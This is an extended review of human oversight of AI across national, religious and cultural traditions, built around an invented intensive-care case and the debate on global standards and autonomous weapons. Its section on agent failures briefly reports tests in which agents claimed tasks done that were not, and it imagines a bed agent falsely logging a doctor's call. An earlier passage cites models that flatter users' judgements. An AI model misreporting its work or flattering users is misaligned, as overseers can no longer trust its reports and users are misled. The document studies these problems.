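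### National differences in attitudes and behaviour

Airline pilots have overseen automated systems for decades, so they are a natural group to compare across cultures. Sherman et al. (1997), in *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation*, surveyed 5,879 pilots from 12 nations. Agreement with 11 statements about automation had an average range of 53 percentage points across nations. This was about four times the range across airlines within one nation, and about six times the range between pilots of automated and standard aircraft. Nations differed most in how much their pilots liked automation and how enthusiastic they were about it.

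These differences in attitude are very large, but they may not predict whether a pilot will notice an autopilot fault and promptly switch it off. The survey also took place in the 1990s, before many of today's pilots began flying.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured the behaviour of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Three of the countries were in East Asia (China, Japan and South Korea), and the others were Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, Australia and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

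People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who did badly in the practice rounds also switched more often than those who did well. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

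This conclusion needs some caution because changing an answer is not always automation bias. The advice was often correct, and when it was, participants who had made a mistake were right to switch. The 16 per cent figure is also less certain than the others because few participants knew much about AI. The average score for knowledge and experience was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study covers a wide range of cultures but does not compare them. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted their results for country so that national differences would not distort the effect of knowledge. Their findings therefore cannot show whether people in Japan defer to AI more than people in Sweden do.

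### Power distance

The most common cultural explanation for poor oversight is power distance, Hofstede's term for how far people in a society accept unequal power and rank. The hypothesis is that junior staff in countries with high power distance are less willing to override an AI system. They may hesitate to contradict the manager who chose it, or they may treat the system itself as an authority. These two possibilities need to be tested separately.

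Evidence on contradicting a superior comes mainly from aviation. Enomoto and Geisler model a copilot who gives information to correct a pilot's mistake. After comparing countries, they conclude that culture, along with other important factors, affects the number of airline accidents. But a copilot who keeps quiet about a captain's error is deferring to a person, so the finding may not apply to people who oversee machines. Accident totals also can't show what anyone said in the cockpit.

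*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, reports evidence on deference to machines from a laboratory experiment with 120 students in each of three countries: the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Students supervised five simulated drones. In one task, software marked possible targets, and students could look at a sharper image before deciding whether to attack.

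| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance score | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Share of cases in which students checked the sharper image | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Share of targets identified correctly | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Wrongly followed the software just after its first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |

Of the three countries, Turkey has the highest power distance score, and its students checked least and followed wrong advice most, as the hypothesis predicts. But students in all three countries accepted the software's alarms about equally often. The Turkish students accepted more false alarms and fewer correct ones. They also reported the least trust in the software, which is odd if they saw it as an authority.

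The results of the second task fit the hypothesis even less well. In this task, software proposed new routes for drones that were in danger of colliding. Chien, Lewis and colleagues found that when the software did not show the reason for a proposal, Taiwanese students accepted about 11 new routes on average, while American and Turkish students accepted between five and six. If power distance caused deference, the Turkish students should have accepted the most.

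When the software also showed the reason for a proposal by highlighting the danger, the difference between the groups largely disappeared. Americans and Turks accepted about 13 proposals, and Taiwanese students about 15. Trust predicted who accepted the unexplained proposals but not who accepted the explained ones. A designer worried about cultural differences could therefore start by showing overseers what the system has seen, although the experiments Green reviews suggest that not every kind of explanation works.

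The Taiwanese students came closest to accepting every proposal from the route planner. Accepting them all would have prevented all damage from drones flying too close together and caused only a few unnecessary detours, because the planner never made a mistake and the alarm that triggered it was right 90 per cent of the time. Chien and colleagues had predicted that Taiwanese students would accept advice they did not understand because it came from an authority, and they describe this as automation bias. Calling it a bias is misleading when the advice was so reliable, though the same willingness could have been dangerous with a less reliable planner.

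The groups also differed in ways unrelated to national culture. The American students studied information science and the others studied business. The Turkish students used computers for about 18 hours a week, the Americans for 25 and the Taiwanese for 31. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such differences as explanations for their results.

None of the participants in the experiment had a boss who had chosen the software, so the experiment could not test the situation that the Confucian duty of remonstrance addresses. Rank may matter a great deal in that situation, but its effect could vary as much by workplace as by country. *Assessing professional cultural differences between airline pilots and air traffic controllers* found that pilots and controllers from the same national background differed in their views of hierarchy and automation. This evidence is weak because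 the study included only 21 pilots and 13 controllers. Still, the data do not justify a regulator in assuming that Turkish or Taiwanese overseers will be less independent than American ones.

### The people around the system

Most of these experiments pair one person with one machine, but Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the people around the system. She draws on sociological research suggesting that professionals develop and use expertise through their dealings with others. On this view, a radiologist's ability to question an AI diagnosis depends partly on whether she has colleagues to discuss it with.

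AI can weaken these relationships. A doctor who used to ask a colleague about a puzzling scan may stop asking once software gives her a precise risk score. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. She expects that professionals who get used to such agreement will become less tolerant of criticism from one another.

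Users also need a working relationship with developers. Users can help select data, monitor models and explain what their profession values. Developers can learn how people really work by watching them as well as interviewing experts. Te Hiku Media employed both language specialists and engineers, which probably helped them trace a fault that the usual accuracy measure had missed. Banks also includes relationships with affected people.

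Banks has not tested her theory by comparing workplaces. It fits the European experiment, where professionals decided without colleagues and later asked for guidance and feedback. But relationships can also make oversight worse. Those professionals' loyalty to their employers made them less willing to act on their own view of fairness. Members of a close team can overlook the same problems, and a hospital that depends on a developer's goodwill may be slow to report faults. Banks partly allows for this by insisting that professionals keep up their relationships even when these involve conflict.

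Her theory doesn't depend on a particular view of what a person is, so liberals and Confucians can accept it equally easily. It also suggests a better way to study culture than giving each country a score. Researchers could ask whether a nurse may call the developer without her manager's permission, or what happened to the last person who reported a fault. They could then compare hospitals that use the same software, within and between countries.

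### The case for less human control

If human review can make decisions worse, people should sometimes have less control over individual cases. In *Meaningful Human Control in Artificial Intelligence*, Zou and Ma (2025) ask when it is appropriate to weaken or exclude doctors' control over AI. Their example is the diagnosis of foraminal stenosis, a narrowing of the openings through which nerves leave the spine.

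Suppose software and a doctor each decide whether a scan shows narrowing. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is right, so the doctor's overrides improve the results only if she is right in more than half the cases she changes. If she overrides the software every time she disagrees, the final diagnoses are her own, and any accuracy advantage the software had is lost. Her review can still help if she overrides only when she has information the software lacks, such as that the patient moved during the scan.

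Most participants in the experiments with drones and job applicants would also have done better by accepting all the advice. But "better" depends on the measure, because professionals who always followed the generic software would have earned more money while discriminating against women. A hospital would likewise have to check whether software with the highest average accuracy missed more cases in some groups of patients.

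Green accepts decisions made mainly or solely by an algorithm if the algorithm is trustworthy for the task and the decision requires little discretion. Reading a scan might qualify if careful tests supported it. Deciding whether to operate requires too much discretion, because it depends on the patient's pain, her other illnesses and the risks she is willing to take. Doctors could therefore let an algorithm read the scan and still decide on the treatment themselves.

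They would still have to monitor the software, since a program that reads images from one scanner accurately may fail when the hospital buys another. If doctors judged a sample of scans without the software, as caseworkers could do with some of their cases to stay in practice, the hospital would see such a decline. If the doctors were right in most of their disagreements with the software, the hospital would have good reason to return the readings to them.

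## One hospital decision under different oversight rules

In this invented case, a 78-year-old woman with severe pneumonia arrives at a hospital, too confused to make decisions. An AI system estimates her chance of surviving intensive care at 12 per cent and recommends comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to prolong life. Two years ago she told her family doctor that she wanted full treatment if she became seriously ill, but she signed nothing. Her husband and son prefer comfort care, while her daughter wants the hospital to do what her mother asked. One intensive care bed is free, and another patient may need it tonight.

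The 12 per cent figure is a prediction. The recommendation also includes a judgement that a chance of about one in eight doesn't justify the suffering or the use of the bed. An overseer has to check both the prediction and the judgement. The table gives one plausible set of answers for each position, though members of every tradition would dispute some of them.

| Position | Who oversees | What triggers review | Overseer's power | Answers to |
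|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | A doctor, guided by the patient's own wishes | The recommendation conflicts with her request, or someone appeals for her | Override the system | The patient or her representative, and the courts |
| Catholic | The doctor treating her | Any recommendation to withhold life support | Override it after weighing the treatment's burdens and benefits | God, the patient and the hospital |
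| Islamic | Three qualified doctors, as in Saudi Arabia | A proposal not to resuscitate or treat | Withhold futile treatment, even if relatives object | God and the health authorities |
| Jewish | A senior doctor, with a rabbi's advice if wanted | Any decision to start or withhold life support | Withhold treatment, but not disconnect a ventilator | God and the courts |
| Confucian | The family, with the patient's own doctor | Any major change of treatment | Accept or reject the recommendation, after hearing the doctor's objections | One another, according to their roles |
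| Ubuntu | Relatives and others close to her, with the doctor | A disagreement, or a pattern that harms a group | Seek agreement and demand changes to the system | The community, including other patients |
| Buddhist | A doctor who attends to her suffering | Signs of avoidable suffering | Override the system or question its goal | Everyone the decision may cause to suffer |
| Indigenous | Her doctor, and representatives her people has chosen | A plan to use the system on the people's members or data | The doctor can override a recommendation, and the people can refuse the system | The people, under its own law |

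### The patient or her family

A liberal would start with what the woman asked for. Her request suggests that she would accept intensive care, but it doesn't entitle her to the bed, because patients have a stronger right to refuse treatment than to demand it. *Limiting life-sustaining treatment for very old ICU patients* (Beil, van Heerden and colleagues, 2023) presents the views of one specialist from each of ten countries and regions on an invented 87-year-old patient. The Norwegian specialist noted that neither patients nor families can demand treatment that doctors consider futile. In Canada, a relative can decide for a patient who is unable to, but must follow the patient's earlier wishes or, if nobody knows them, the patient's best interests.

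Some writers who value autonomy would still involve the family closely. Gómez-Vírseda, de Maeseneer and Gastmans (2020), in *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics*, point to evidence that focusing only on individual choice fits poorly with what dying patients prefer. On their view, the doctor might ask the husband and daughter what the woman meant by "full treatment".

For *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* (2025), Zhao, Birchley and Huxtable interviewed 35 doctors, nurses, social workers and volunteers who provide palliative care in eastern China. All of them tended to put the family's decision first, even when the patient disagreed. One doctor described a 97-year-old man who had said he did not want a breathing tube. His son insisted on one, and the man died soon afterwards, probably in great pain. Interviewees also cited the law. Zhao and colleagues read Article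 1219 of China's Civil Code as letting relatives consent for a patient if staff consider this appropriate, even when the patient is competent.

In the same interviews, many staff said they felt uneasy when a family's decision caused avoidable suffering. One cancer doctor refuses to admit patients whose relatives want to hide the truth from them until the end. A nurse said that if a family will not give way, she asks the patient whether they want to authorise somebody else. Even so, Zhao and colleagues conclude that staff usually respect a patient's choice only once the family has accepted it.

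Families do not reliably know what patients want. *The attitudes about life-sustaining treatment among cardiac surgery ICU patients* compared Chinese patients' views on life support with their relatives' views. Agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the same unit, 78 per cent of patients who gave up treatment did so at their family's suggestion, and only one patient made the decision personally. In Taiwan, *Preferences on the Timing of Initiating Advance Care Planning* found that terminally ill cancer patients and their carers largely agreed about when to plan and when to withdraw some treatments. However, patients and carers who agree about timing in general can still disagree about a particular decision.

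Societies with a shared Confucian heritage could also reach opposite results in the invented case. Suppose doctors considered the woman terminally ill. *Forgoing life-sustaining treatment* explains that in Taiwan, if a patient can't express her will and has signed no directive, her spouse's consent to forgo treatment takes priority over a child's objection. The husband would prevail and the woman would receive comfort care. In South Korea, relatives must agree unanimously when they decide for a patient who left no document, so the daughter could block the husband's choice. In *사전연명의료의향서 350만명 시대…임종 앞에선 여전히 어려운 선택*, 정 (2026) reports that 59 per cent of a citizens' panel favoured requiring only a majority of the family. Under that rule, the husband and son would outvote the daughter.

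South Korea also shows how quickly practice can change. Luo, Cho and Cho (2026), in *From cultural constraints to structural resilience*, report that registered advance directives there rose from under 100,000 in 2018, when a new law took effect, to over 3 million by August 2025. China had fewer than 50,000 living wills by 2022. Luo and colleagues think laws, insurance and state capacity explain these figures better than culture does, but their comparison of four countries cannot prove it.

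Families still play a large role in Korean decisions to forgo life support. Kim Dong-hyun reports in iNews24 (2026) that there were 538,749 such decisions by the end of August 2026. About 45 per cent rested on the patient's own documents and 32 per cent on relatives' statements about what the patient wanted. In the remaining 24 per cent, the family decided unanimously. Koreans also disagree about the family's role. One nurse in *Attitudes of nurses toward life-sustaining treatment and its influencing factors* said the decision belongs to the patient, while another said the eldest son or another male relative often makes it.

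Family authority can also have a practical basis. *Moral challenges and understanding of clinical ethics in Tanzanian hospitals* notes that relatives usually bring the patient in and pay for treatment, and mentions proposals for shared decision-making based on Ubuntu. But if the husband is paying, his preference for comfort care may partly reflect the cost, so an overseer should ask about money before taking his view as evidence of what his wife wanted. Ubuntu does not settle whether he should prevail, since Gyekye's moderate version gives her rights against her relatives.

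Buddhists could disagree about whether a small chance of recovery justifies the suffering. *Family meetings and end-of-life decision-making in Thai critically ill patients* (Chatrkaw, Champunot and Riyakul, 2012) analysed 31 family meetings in Thailand, a mostly Buddhist country. Most families wanted every treatment except resuscitation, but the summary does not connect their choices with Buddhist teaching.

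### One doctor or a panel

In Saudi Arabia, three doctors, including the consultant in charge, must agree on a do-not-resuscitate order. They inform the family but don't need its authorisation. *Supporting Families During End-of-Life Care in Intensive Care Units* (Alshehri, Almutairi and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1988 fatwa.

Mohiuddin, Suleman and colleagues (2020), in *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support?*, reviewed 16 rulings by Muslim jurists, and all but one allowed doctors to forgo life-sustaining treatment under certain conditions. The one jurist who refused, Hani al-Jubayr, was answering a question about a patient in great pain who wanted to end his life. The jurists disagree about the family's role. The Saudi committee lets three specialists overrule relatives, whereas an Indian council lets relatives ask doctors to remove a ventilator once the doctors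 have lost hope. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* criticises the Saudi guidelines for paying little attention to patients and families.

The conditions in these rulings could help the woman. The jurists require inevitable death or no chance of survival, and one in eight patients like her survives. Three doctors applying the standard strictly could not withhold treatment based on the AI's estimate, though they might still give the bed to someone else. Each doctor should form a view before seeing the estimate, because otherwise it may sway all three.

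A single doctor can decide faster, but the result depends on which doctor is on duty. In England and Norway, the intensive care specialist decides. Beil and colleagues consulted a specialist from each country. The English specialist would have given the 87-year-old a trial of intensive care, but the Norwegian would not have admitted her. Norway has only about five intensive care beds per 100,000 people, which probably affects what its doctors consider futile. Catholic doctors could also disagree, because their church lets patients forgo treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits but does not say whether a 12 per cent chance is enough.

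Specialists in Brazil and Hong Kong described trials of three to five days, an option the AI's recommendation did not include. A trial would respect the woman's request and show whether she responds to treatment. If she got worse, the doctors could stop and free the bed.

Israeli law makes a trial harder to end. *Beyond cultural stereotyping* explains that doctors there may withhold treatment but may not interrupt a continuous one such as ventilation, even if the patient asks them to. They may stop dialysis, because it consists of separate sessions. One proposed compromise was a timer that would divide ventilation into sessions too, much as a timer lets observant Jews switch off lights on the Sabbath. Without such a timer, an Israeli doctor would have to consider tonight whether the woman might spend months on a ventilator. Jewish authorities disagree about when treatment may be stopped.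 *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* quotes a sixteenth-century ruling that forbids hastening death but permits removing something that merely delays it, and people still dispute which of these applies to switching off a ventilator.

Israel also requires hospitals to have ethics committees that include a jurist, doctors, a nurse and a public or religious representative. Their decisions are binding on certain matters, such as whether to treat a competent patient who refuses care. But *From statutory mandate to institutional integration* (Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 institutions and found that more than half had committees that held at most one meeting and received at most one application a year. A committee that meets so rarely could help write the hospital's rules, but would be little use to a family with a few hours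 to decide.

### An appeal or a group complaint

The daughter could ask for another doctor to review the decision. This might get her mother the bed, if a doctor is available tonight. But a review of one file would probably miss a fault in how the system learned to predict survival.

Suppose the hospital's records contain 100 earlier patients like her. Doctors gave 40 of them intensive care, and 10 survived. The other 60 received comfort care, and 2 survived. A system that learned from all 100 would estimate a 12 per cent chance of survival, although 25 per cent of those who had intensive care survived. Her chance with intensive care may be lower than 25 per cent, because doctors probably chose the stronger patients. But the estimate would still partly reflect past decisions not to give intensive care to people like her, and doctors who followed it would add more of those decisions to the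 records.

An association of older patients could find this by asking for survival figures by age and treatment, the kind of group complaint that Ubuntu supports. An Indigenous people could demand the figures for its own members and refuse to let the hospital use the system on them until the developer corrected it. Some members might want the system anyway, and the group's refusal should not determine whether any one of them accepts intensive care. Either complaint would take months, so it could protect later patients but not this woman.

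### Four hundred recommendations a day

Now suppose the system makes 400 recommendations a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 20 staff hours. If one case in ten also needed a half-hour family meeting, those 40 meetings would take another 20 hours, so a hospital that followed the Confucian or Ubuntu answer would need many more staff.

Oversight becomes harder if an AI agent also assigns beds by itself. It might reserve a bed, book a porter, postpone an operation and reverse all three when an ambulance arrives. Having staff approve every step would defeat the purpose of the agent, and monthly reviews would come too late for patients it had already harmed.

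For such agents, Baum and colleagues base anticipatory oversight on a written "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the hospital, it might include:

- **purposes**, such as giving beds to patients who are likely to benefit;
- **limits on authority**, such as letting the agent reserve a bed for two hours but not move anyone out of intensive care;
- **considerations** for cases the rules don't settle, such as earlier requests and the burden of treatment;
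- **triggers for calling a person**, such as a conflict between the recommendation and the patient's wishes.

The agent then works within the agenda. Staff inspect what it did, revise the agenda and start again. They still review individual cases, but only those that a trigger flags. If triggers flagged 5 per cent of the 400 cases, the same 20 staff hours would allow an hour for each. The woman's case would be among them, because her request conflicts with the recommendation. This approach is only worthwhile if the triggers flag the right cases, so staff would also have to examine some of the other 380.

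Inspection has to cover patterns as well as single decisions. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, yet over a week it mostly turns away students. A bed agent could likewise have a sensible reason each time it makes an older patient wait, and still leave older patients waiting longest.

Baum and colleagues use the term "strict moral answerability" for the agenda-setter's duty to answer for harm even without fault. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation and justification to those with standing to ask, but does not necessarily deserve blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people need not answer for a harm if they had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions. The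 hospital's medical director may never have heard of this patient, but she chose the conditions under which the agent ranked the patient.

This is convincing as a claim about explanations. If the woman dies after the agent gives the bed to someone else, her daughter should be able to learn why, even if everyone acted reasonably. The director may justify the decision, offer an excuse or apologise. The software's provider may also owe a full answer, and neither can avoid answering by blaming the other. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

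### Whose reasons go into the agenda

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. They leave out institutions and overseers who share the task, so a hospital would have to extend it. Naming the medical director as the person responsible settles who must answer, but the traditions disagree about what her role requires, and therefore about what she should write.

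A liberal would want the patient's recorded wishes among the considerations, and a Confucian would want the family's agreement. A director following the Saudi model would forbid the agent to treat anyone as beyond help until three doctors had said so. In an Israeli hospital, the agenda would have to treat starting a ventilator as a step that staff may be unable to reverse. An Indigenous people might insist on writing the part of the agenda that applies to its members. Even a trigger that everyone accepts, such as "call someone when the family disagrees", does not specify whom the agent should call.

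A hospital could reduce this disagreement by asking patients on admission, while they can still answer, who should decide for them. A woman who trusts her husband could name him, and another could name her daughter or insist on her own instructions. This works for decisions about a patient's own treatment but not for deciding who gets the bed, because two patients with different instructions may both need it and the agent must apply one rule to both.

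Hong Kong's rules suggest how to separate these questions. As Beil and colleagues report, official guidance there recognises that the family may have a larger role than in Western societies, but also that doctors need not grant requests that make inequitable demands on resources. Intensive care units turn away up to 15 per cent of patients in favour of others more likely to benefit. The agenda could similarly let patients choose who speaks for them while applying one published rule to scarce beds. People from every tradition could then debate that rule before their own relatives needed a bed.

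### Four ways the agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which the process can break down, and each helps to show who should answer.

A specification failure occurs when the agenda itself is incomplete or unsuitable. The director might tell the agent to save as many lives as possible per bed and forget to mention patients' earlier requests. The agent would then pass over the woman exactly as instructed, and the director would be at fault.

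In a translation failure, the agenda is sound but the software cannot represent it. The hospital might want to give strong weight to a patient's earlier request unless her condition has changed in ways she did not foresee. If the software only has a box marked "full treatment: yes or no", it cannot record that exception. The software provider should be held responsible, though a director who knew about the box and used the system anyway would share the fault.

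A compliance failure happens when the software contains the right rule but the agent does not follow it. For example, the agent might give away the bed without calling a doctor and record that it had called one. This is a realistic worry, since Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The provider is again mainly accountable, but the hospital could check the agent's reports against its own telephone records.

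When inspection fails, the other three failures go uncorrected. The records might show that older patients wait longest, but nobody reads them, or staff sign a monthly form without looking. The hospital is then at fault, unless the provider's records are too poor to reveal the pattern. Relatives and patient groups could help if they had access to the results and the means to challenge them. Baum and colleagues think affected people need both, though a hospital that only informs families of its decisions would give them neither.

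Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents fully meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, and conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. Meanwhile, the hospital could let the system estimate survival and suggest beds, but leave the assignment to its staff.

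## Should there be one global standard of human oversight?

A hospital can write its own rules for an AI system, but the company that sells the system may supply hospitals in fifty countries. If each country sets its own standard of oversight, the company has to build for all of them or sell only where the rules are easiest. A single global standard would avoid this problem, but whoever chooses it may not consider the ideas about family, community or God that people hold elsewhere.

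### What states have agreed so far

The broadest text is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. The paragraph also extends human oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". This wording allows for the parents' councils and residents' associations that Catholic and African ideas support, but it doesn't specify what such a body could decide.

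Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts, but "as a rule" not over life and death. Paragraph 26 is stricter, stating that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. The difference matters for automatic emergency braking in cars. Read literally, paragraph 26 requires a human to make the final decision, which no driver could do in time, while "as a rule" in paragraph 36 allows an exception.

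UNESCO asks states to apply its Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Its constitution requires them to report on what they have done, but a person whose benefits an automated system wrongly stopped cannot sue under the Recommendation.

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the Council's first detailed resolution devoted to AI alone, and 13 states from four UN regions sponsored it, according to the legal scholar Yuval Shany in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The preamble calls for "meaningful human oversight", while the operative part calls on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to address the harms, with allowance for different national contexts and capacities. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) reports a further demand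 that a human check every decision in which AI plays a part, which, taken literally, would include routine decisions such as filtering spam.

Council resolutions are not legally binding, although the human rights treaties this one draws on bind the states that ratified them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty that requires oversight suited to the context and the risk, but it binds only states that ratify it and does not cover national defence.

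### Universal human rights

If an AI system wrongly flags a claimant as a fraud, she loses her income whether she lives in Lagos or Lyon. Universalists conclude that she needs the same protection in both cities. The UN human rights office took this view in a 2026 report. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants people to have a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and access to human review. It also wants states to forgo systems whose risks they cannot reduce enough.

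Pak-Hang Wong warned in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that bad actors can use exceptions for culture to escape ethical demands in two ways. A government can claim that its people have never valued privacy, or that they hold a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Either claim could shield a surveillance system from criticism, even if nobody has consulted the people under surveillance.

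Wong's warning does not mean that every appeal to culture is an excuse. Suspicion is reasonable when the people disadvantaged by a supposed value have had no chance to reject it, or when officials quote only the parts of a tradition that suit them. For example, a ministry that abolished the right of appeal in the name of Confucian harmony would be leaving out the Confucian duty to remonstrate.

Wong also criticises the human rights approach itself for taking too little account of cultural differences, according to Coeckelbergh's *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025). Western countries often shape the human rights agenda, and people interpret the same right differently. More fundamentally, some cultures may care less about individual rights than about the community. Coeckelbergh adds that dignity, the usual foundation for these rights, can be too vague to guide anyone, since people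 have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

Some evidence supports the charge that current standards export Western assumptions. Ziesche (2023), in *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, cites a 2020 inventory of 167 AI ethics guidelines, of which 15 came from Asia and one from Africa. UNESCO acknowledges in the preamble to its AI ethics recommendation that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate".

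These figures show who wrote the guidelines, but not who would reject them. China, South Korea and the Philippines have all chosen to give individuals a right against solely automated decisions. Ziesche compared ten non-Western concepts with lists of Western principles and judged seven fully compatible and three partly compatible. The three were the Buddhist denial of a self, Ubuntu, and Chinese ideas of virtuous government and social harmony. But this is one researcher's reading of brief descriptions, and he leaves open the reverse question of whether Western principles conflict with other people's values.

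A better reply for universalists is that human rights change as more people interpret them. The UN human rights office now wants states to look for collective and cumulative harms, which would include the damage to relationships that concerns Ubuntu's defenders. This reply does not satisfy someone who rejects individual rights altogether, but it weakens the claim that a rights-based standard can protect only isolated individuals.

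### Local standards

Pluralists want countries and communities to set their own standards and look for common ground through dialogue. Coeckelbergh traces this approach to two scholars of information ethics, Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro. Ess thinks cultures can share some core values but live by them in different ways. Capurro builds on the religious thinker Raimon Panikkar's view that no culture is complete, so each can learn from the others. Neither accepts the relativist view that anything goes, which would leave no basis for criticising another society or one's own.

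Coeckelbergh also draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw ethics as a process of experiment. AI is new enough that nobody knows the best way to oversee it, so it helps if countries try different arrangements. For example, South Korea and Taiwan give relatives different powers over life support. If hospitals in both places used the same AI system, researchers could compare how often patients received the treatment they had asked for.

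But patients cannot choose which experiment they are in, and the local standard may be whatever the most powerful people there prefer. Companies could also test risky systems where the rules are weakest. Pluralists can answer by setting a limit that no local standard may cross. In paragraph 14, UNESCO lets individuals or groups define "quality of life", as long as nobody's human rights are violated. Human rights then take priority over local standards, so this kind of pluralism is closer to universalism than some of its supporters may want.

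Coeckelbergh doubts that open dialogue can succeed while governments treat AI as a contest between nations. He points out that the United States and the EU invoke human rights in their competition with China, while China emphasises social stability. This suggests that governments can also use universal values as excuses.

He also objects that AI ethics centres on human beings. In New Zealand, the Whanganui River has legal personhood, which reflects a Māori view of all life as interconnected. Suppose an AI system decided how much water farmers could take from a river. A rule that let only "affected persons" complain might exclude the river, unless the law allowed its human guardians to complain on its behalf. New Zealand could add that provision to its own law much more easily than to a global standard.

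### A minimum that people accept for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how people with opposed religions and philosophies could share a just constitution. He proposed an "overlapping consensus", in which they accept the same political principles, each for moral reasons found in their own view. He contrasted this with a truce, which the parties keep only while it suits them.

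The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people could agree on a result or a modest rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. He called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" (1995). For example, three judges may all rule that an employer must rehire a worker, though one cares about fairness, another about economic efficiency and the third about precedent. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a similar agreement from the late 1940s, when thinkers of rival schools accepted a list of human rights provided that nobody asked them why.

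A minimum standard of human oversight could apply whenever an AI system seriously affects someone. An identifiable person or body would need the power to correct or stop the system, would have to hear complaints from the affected person or a representative, and would have to answer for the outcome. Liberals could accept this because they think power over people must be justified to those people, and Muslims could accept it on the grounds that only an accountable human can hold a trust. Confucians could cite the duty to remonstrate, and followers of Gyekye could cite the right to be heard. Each country could still decide whether the overseer should be a doctor, a panel or a council of elders.

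The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethics of dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace, but Coeckelbergh objects that not everyone wants rights or dignity as the foundation. A minimum made up of procedures partly avoids this objection, but it isn't neutral. If a patient can complain on her own behalf, she can challenge her family, which Joseph Chan's version of Confucianism allows and Ruiping Fan's resists. Defenders of the minimum should admit that they are siding with the patient. They have good reason to side with her, because she has the most to lose and is often the least able to make others listen.

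Another difficulty is that people can agree on words and disagree about cases. Sunstein also noticed that citizens may all endorse free speech in a constitution and then dispute what it protects. The judges he described had agreed on who got the job back, whereas states that endorse "meaningful human oversight" may not have agreed on what it requires in any particular case.

### Autonomous weapons as a test

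A common minimum standard should be easiest to agree on for decisions to kill. In the survey on military AI, people in all nine countries firmly opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, and Pope Leo's encyclical denies that AI has a conscience or bears responsibility. The World Council of Churches, whose members are mostly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox, holds that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines "undermines the God-given dignity of every human being". The council belongs to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, and so does Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement with roots in Japan that does not believe in a creator. The Holy See, which takes part in the UN talks as a state, has called for a binding treaty.

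The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The draft contained one promising candidate for the minimum, that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed this but argued that responsibility means nothing without meaningful human control over the weapon. The objection is strong, because a commander who only had to accept responsibility could release a weapon whose behaviour she could not predict and promise to answer for whatever it did.

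States disagreed about what control requires. The World Council of Churches wants people to be able to interrupt a weapon "at any stage", operators to understand it fully, and humans to remain accountable. The drafters preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states whether this phrase would allow people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Such anticipatory oversight could cover a drone that had lost radio contact, if its commander had confined it to a small area and a short time. The drone would still fail the churches' standard, because nobody could interrupt it.

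The phrase's legal role also changed across drafts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that would have prohibited using weapons without such judgement and control. The CCW GGE LAWS (2025) draft, dated 18 December, still treats them as necessary, and tells states not to make or acquire weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in early 2026 the chair explained that he had moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. This made it harder to argue that the laws of war already require human control.

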